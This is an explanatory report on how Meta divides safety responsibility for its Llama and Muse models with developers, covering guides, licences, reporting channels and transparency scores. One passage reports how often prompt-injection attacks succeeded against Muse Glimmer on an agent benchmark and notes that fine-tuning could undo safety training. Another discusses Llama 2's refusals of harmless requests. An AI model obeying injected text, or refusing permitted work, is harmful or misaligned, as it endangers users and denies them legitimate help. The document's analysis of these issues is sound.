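But the card names none of the Llama Protections tools. Meta says it tested Muse Glimmer with filters on prompts and responses, but it doesn't identify the filters. A developer could probably use Llama Guard 4 with Muse Glimmer, since a guard model needs only the text of a conversation. The match would be imperfect because Meta trained Muse Glimmer on more than 100 languages but tested Llama Guard 4 on eight.

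Muse Glimmer needs protection against prompt injection. On Siren AgentDojo, a test of such attacks on AI agents, 28.4% of attacks succeeded against it. The rate was 25.6% for Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, two models of similar size. An assistant that manages someone's files and messages reads a lot of text from strangers, so a failure rate above one in four is serious. Meta gives no figure for Muse Glimmer with Prompt Guard 2 or LlamaFirewall added, so developers can't tell from the card how much those tools would help.

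Meta then released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, small enough to run on two linked high-end Apple desktops. Its licence, the Muse Model License, has some commercial restrictions but lets many developers use the model for free. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

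Meta emphasized model-level safety more for Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, explains that the open version had extra safety training to make it resist misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta reported strong safeguards across the risks it measured and said the model met its framework's thresholds for release.

On the day of the release, PyTorch also announced support for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open with its TorchTitan software. Developers need fine-tuning to adapt the model to their products, but other people could use it to undo the extra safety training.

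## Who is responsible for a deployed Llama model

Meta has told developers from the start that they are responsible for the safety of what they build on Llama. In its July 2023 guide, Meta gave them "a critical role" in deploying products responsibly. It also made them "responsible for assessing risks" and for applying best practices to ensure safety. The April and July 2024 editions repeat the sentence about assessing risks word for word. But Meta added duties over the years and worded some of them more firmly.

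### How the duties grew

The table follows the duties through three editions of the guide and the Llama 4 model card of April 2025, which NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* reproduces.

| Subject | July 2023 guide | April 2024 guide | July 2024 guide | Llama 4 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product's risks | Assess them and apply best practices | Same | Same | Test and tune the model for the application |
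| Filters | Consider them for inputs and outputs | Same, with Llama Guard 2 recommended | Deploy safeguards that suit each tool | Deploy protections such as Llama Guard |
| Code | None until the August addendum | Study the risks of malware and insecure code | Same, with final responsibility for safeguards | – |
| Outside tools | – | – | Vet the providers and take responsibility for the connection | Protect the system when connecting tools |
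| Languages | Cover every language used where the product is available | Same | Also take responsibility for unsupported languages | Take responsibility for languages beyond the 12 supported |
| Images | – | – | – | Take responsibility for uses beyond the five images Meta tested |

Most of the new duties came with new abilities. Llama 3.1 could call outside tools, so Meta made developers responsible for connecting those tools, told them to choose reputable providers, and asked them to tell users when a tool had helped produce an answer. Llama 4's training data included 200 languages, but Meta supports only 12 of them and leaves safety in the others to the developers who use them. Meta had already said in its 2023 guide that it was critical to evaluate filters carefully in languages other than English.

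Meta made developers' existing duty regarding code stricter in 2024. In April, it asked them to consider how bad actors might get a model to write malware. In July, it added that they are "ultimately responsible for exploring and implementing mitigations and safeguards" that suit their product. It also said developers "should deploy" safeguards for code, which it had previously recommended.

Another edit softened the wording by presenting much the same duty as a freedom. In 2023, Meta said developers would "need to ensure that their products are safe". From April 2024, it said they would "have more power to ensure" this, and it put the developer "in the driver seat". Developers now had a longer list of duties, but they had carried the general responsibility since Llama 2.

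Most of the list is advice. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that use of the models is subject to the licence and the Acceptable Use Policy, and that developers "should also take advantage of" the guide's best practices. Licensees agree to the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids using the model for crime, weapons, malware, disinformation and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things. It also forbids developers from hiding known dangers of their system from end users.

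The policy doesn't require anyone to test a product or install a filter. A developer could ignore most of the guide and still comply if nobody used the product for something forbidden. But developers still have a reason to add filters, because they promise not to "allow others to use" Llama in forbidden ways.

The Llama 4 card describes large language models as "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and calls for additional guardrails "as required". Here too, the developer decides in practice what is required.

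### Meta's case for sharing responsibility

When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it argued that some safety measures are effective only if the company that trains the model carries them out, while others work only if a developer builds them into a particular application. A developer who downloads Llama can't change the data that Meta first trained it on. Meta doesn't know whether the developer is building a medical chatbot or a homework helper, and an answer that suits one may be wrong for the other.

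The April 2024 guide uses the question "How does a ponzi scheme operate?" to show that the right response can depend on the application. A full answer would help a student but might also help a swindler. If a developer makes the system stricter, it becomes more likely to block harmless questions, such as how to protect oneself from identity theft. Meta thought this trade-off was "probably impossible" to avoid, and left developers to decide how strict to be for their own users.

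Meta concluded that deploying AI safely is "a shared responsibility of everyone in the ecosystem". The AI Alliance's *Open Innovation Principles for AI* also makes safety the responsibility of everyone in the AI supply chain, but Meta co-founded the Alliance, so this is not independent support.

Meta's argument about who is able to do what is convincing, but it is less helpful when somebody fails to do their part. Suppose a shop deploys Llama without filters and its chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions. Meta explains why the shop should have added filters, but doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that it did.

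Meta kept responsibility for training the model and testing it for risks. It chose the training data, excluded some sources that contained a lot of personal information, and fine-tuned the model on examples of safe answers. It then trained the model further using people's ratings of its responses. Internal and external experts red-teamed Llama 3, and Meta tested it for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation. For Llama 4, Meta gave extra attention to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, child safety and cyberattacks.

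Meta also decides whether to release a model. In April 2024 it was training a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and it said that after safety evaluations it would decide "when, whether, and how to open source" the model. Three months later it released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Developers have no part in this decision, and Meta can't reverse it once the weights are released.

Meta is a deploying developer too, since it built its assistant, Meta AI, on Llama 3. It filtered both users' prompts and the model's replies. A request for help stealing money from one's boss, for instance, would trigger a classifier. Meta also used language models built to catch safety violations and let users rate answers. It said that any developer "needs to adopt additional mitigations" beyond those in the model, but other companies could decide for themselves whether to use filters.

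### Fewer refusals and optional filters

Some developers had complained that Llama 2 refused harmless requests. Meta gave the example of "How do I kill a computer program?", which looks a little like a question about killing a person. It trained Llama 3 on examples of how such questions differ and reported that the new model was "significantly less likely" to refuse by mistake.

Meta continued this work with Llama 4. According to the model card on NVIDIA's site, Meta put "a great emphasis" on reducing refusals of harmless prompts and removed preachy language from the model's answers. Meta also offers developers a sample system prompt to adapt. The sample tells the model not to refuse prompts about political and social issues, and says it need not be respectful when a user asks it to say something rude.

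Reducing false refusals doesn't have to make a model less safe. A model that can tell a program from a person should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But if Meta is right that some trade-off is unavoidable, a model trained to answer more borderline questions may also answer more harmful ones. Neither the April 2024 announcement nor the Llama 4 card gives rates for false refusals and harmful answers, so developers can't tell from them how the balance changed.

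The filters remained optional, so a developer who had relied on Llama 2's caution might have needed to add some when moving to Llama 3. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the filters or retrain the model.

### Four ways to report a problem

The Acceptable Use Policy gives four channels for reports, each for a different kind of problem:

- The issues page of Llama's GitHub repository is for problems with the model itself.
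- An output feedback form is for risky content that the model has generated.
- Meta's bug bounty, a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, is for bugs and security concerns.
- An email address is for violations of the policy and for unlicensed uses of Llama.

A user whose chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine would report it through the form. Someone who finds a company using Llama to write fake reviews would report it by email. The policy still lists these channels, though Meta dropped them from its guide in July 2024.

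All four depend on somebody making a report, because Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded model. This protects the privacy of people who use Llama on their own computers but also hides most violations from the company.

The FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the grid in the city of Burlington. Meta explains that the policy prohibits this because the grid is critical infrastructure. If the company went ahead on its own servers, Meta would find out only if an employee, a customer or a journalist told it.

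The licence makes such reports slightly easier. Anyone who distributes a product that incorporates Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama", so an unhappy user can at least find out which company made the model. The label is less useful against deliberate misuse, since a person who runs scams with Llama has no reason to display it.

Cloud companies that host Llama can fill part of the gap and may add their own terms, but they can't help with copies that people run elsewhere.

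### What Meta discloses about use and enforcement

Meta appears to have published no figures on how many reports it receives or how often it enforces the policy. The best evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers from Stanford and other universities scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Each of the 100 questions was worth one point. Meta submitted its own answers, with Llama 4 as its main model.

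Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists the results question by question. These are Meta's points in the five areas that bear most directly on deployed models:

| Area | Meta's points |
|---|---|
| Safeguards and guidance for products built on the model | 4 of 5 |
| Acceptable Use Policy | 2 of 5 |
| Monitoring after release | 2 of 7 |
| Impact, including who uses the model | 1 of 7 |
| Usage data | 0 of 5 |

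Meta did well on what it offers developers, earning points for Llama Guard, the Developer Use Guide and its tools for detecting AI-generated audio. It also earned points for stating which uses it forbids, running a bug bounty and telling researchers how to report flaws responsibly.

Meta did badly at disclosing what happens after release. It disclosed nothing about how or how often it enforces its policy, how it handles reports of misuse, or what users complain about. It also gave no breakdown of Llama's use by country or type of task.

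Meta can fairly reply that it doesn't know much of this, because it can't observe downloaded models. The index makes some allowance for that. A company gets the point for the question about outside products if it says it has no figures, and the enforcement points if it says it doesn't enforce its policy. Meta comes close to answering the first question in its FAQ, but it left both blank in its submission. It could also count the emails sent to its own address, or say how many led to action, without seeing anyone's prompts.

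Meta learns about some deployments when developers volunteer the information. It earned its only point for impact from a web page of success stories, including one about a coding company that reported time savings of more than 30% with Llama 4. Meta does not publish a similar collection of failures.

Meta's total score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the criteria changed between the two editions and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions and kept only nine unchanged. But Amazon lost just two points and Google six under the new criteria, so Meta's 29-point drop probably also reflects a decline in disclosure.

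IBM also releases its model's weights and scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so open weights don't explain the low score either. Stanford HAI warns against assuming that a company with open models is open about its practices or about how people use those models.

Other open-weight companies have objected to being judged this way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral said a different safety survey penalized open-source efforts. Mistral argued that businesses can build the controls they need into an open model, and that outside scrutiny of such models is a check on a few powerful companies.

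This argument is close to Meta's own, and is a reasonable objection to any survey that counts only the safeguards a model's maker runs itself. It applies less to the transparency index, which gave Meta full credit for offering safeguards to others. People who examine a model from outside also learn little about how it is being used, and information about use was Meta's weakest area.

### Whether developers can do the job

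Meta's approach works only if developers know what to do. Soon after Llama 2 came out, the Washington think tank New America doubted that they would. Its *Responsible Use* (2023) said that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in developers, and that even those with the best intentions might struggle to act responsibly. It found Meta's guide a good discussion but "somewhat frustratingly inspecific", and asked for more technical detail and for hypothetical products to show how a team might work through the problems.

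The review gives the example of a team building a chatbot that compares colleges, which wants to be sure the chatbot never recommends violence. Keeping the product's purpose narrow is a better defence than removing all violent language from the underlying model, because the model could then fail to recognise a violent question it needed to block. If the chatbot answers only questions about colleges, it can refuse a request for a chlorine gas recipe without having to assess how dangerous it is.

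Even so, New America did not think Meta should take this responsibility back from developers. It said of Meta's demands that "it is a lot to ask, but it is not too much", since many security flaws come from developers who paid too little attention to abuse. The reviewers mainly asked for better instructions.

Meta partly met that request. The review appeared a month before Purple Llama, and the 2024 guides could point developers to Llama Guard, Code Shield and CyberSecEval. The guides also gave more concrete advice, such as the example about Ponzi schemes and the chapter on tools. But the paragraph on choosing a use case, which the reviewers had singled out as too brief, was the same in July 2024 as in July 2023. Meta still hadn't taken a hypothetical product through all four stages.

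*The State of Open Source Trust*, a survey by the AI Alliance, gives some idea of how developers saw their own position in 2024. Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed 100 members and received 110 responses, about half of them from large businesses. The survey was not independent of Meta, which led the group responsible for it together with IBM. Six of the 11 contributors worked for the two companies, including Joseph Spisak and one other at Meta.

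Respondents rated safety as a concern for their applications at about 8 out of 10, mainly for legal reasons, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. They learned most of what they knew about AI safety from their own teams and from NIST, the US standards agency. Two thirds had not come across a use that was too risky to deploy, so as many as a third had. Spisak and colleagues present the two-thirds figure as a challenge to "many narratives".

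These answers are weak evidence about what companies do. People who join an alliance with a safety group probably care about safety more than most developers do, and the respondents were describing their own conduct. They also used many models besides Llama, so the survey can't show how many Llama products have filters.

The survey's most useful result is that respondents did not trust the existing safety benchmarks. They most often asked for better evaluations, followed by automated red teaming and better guardrails. Meta's guides make developers responsible for assessing the risks of their products, but many of the developers surveyed doubted that they had good enough tests to do it.
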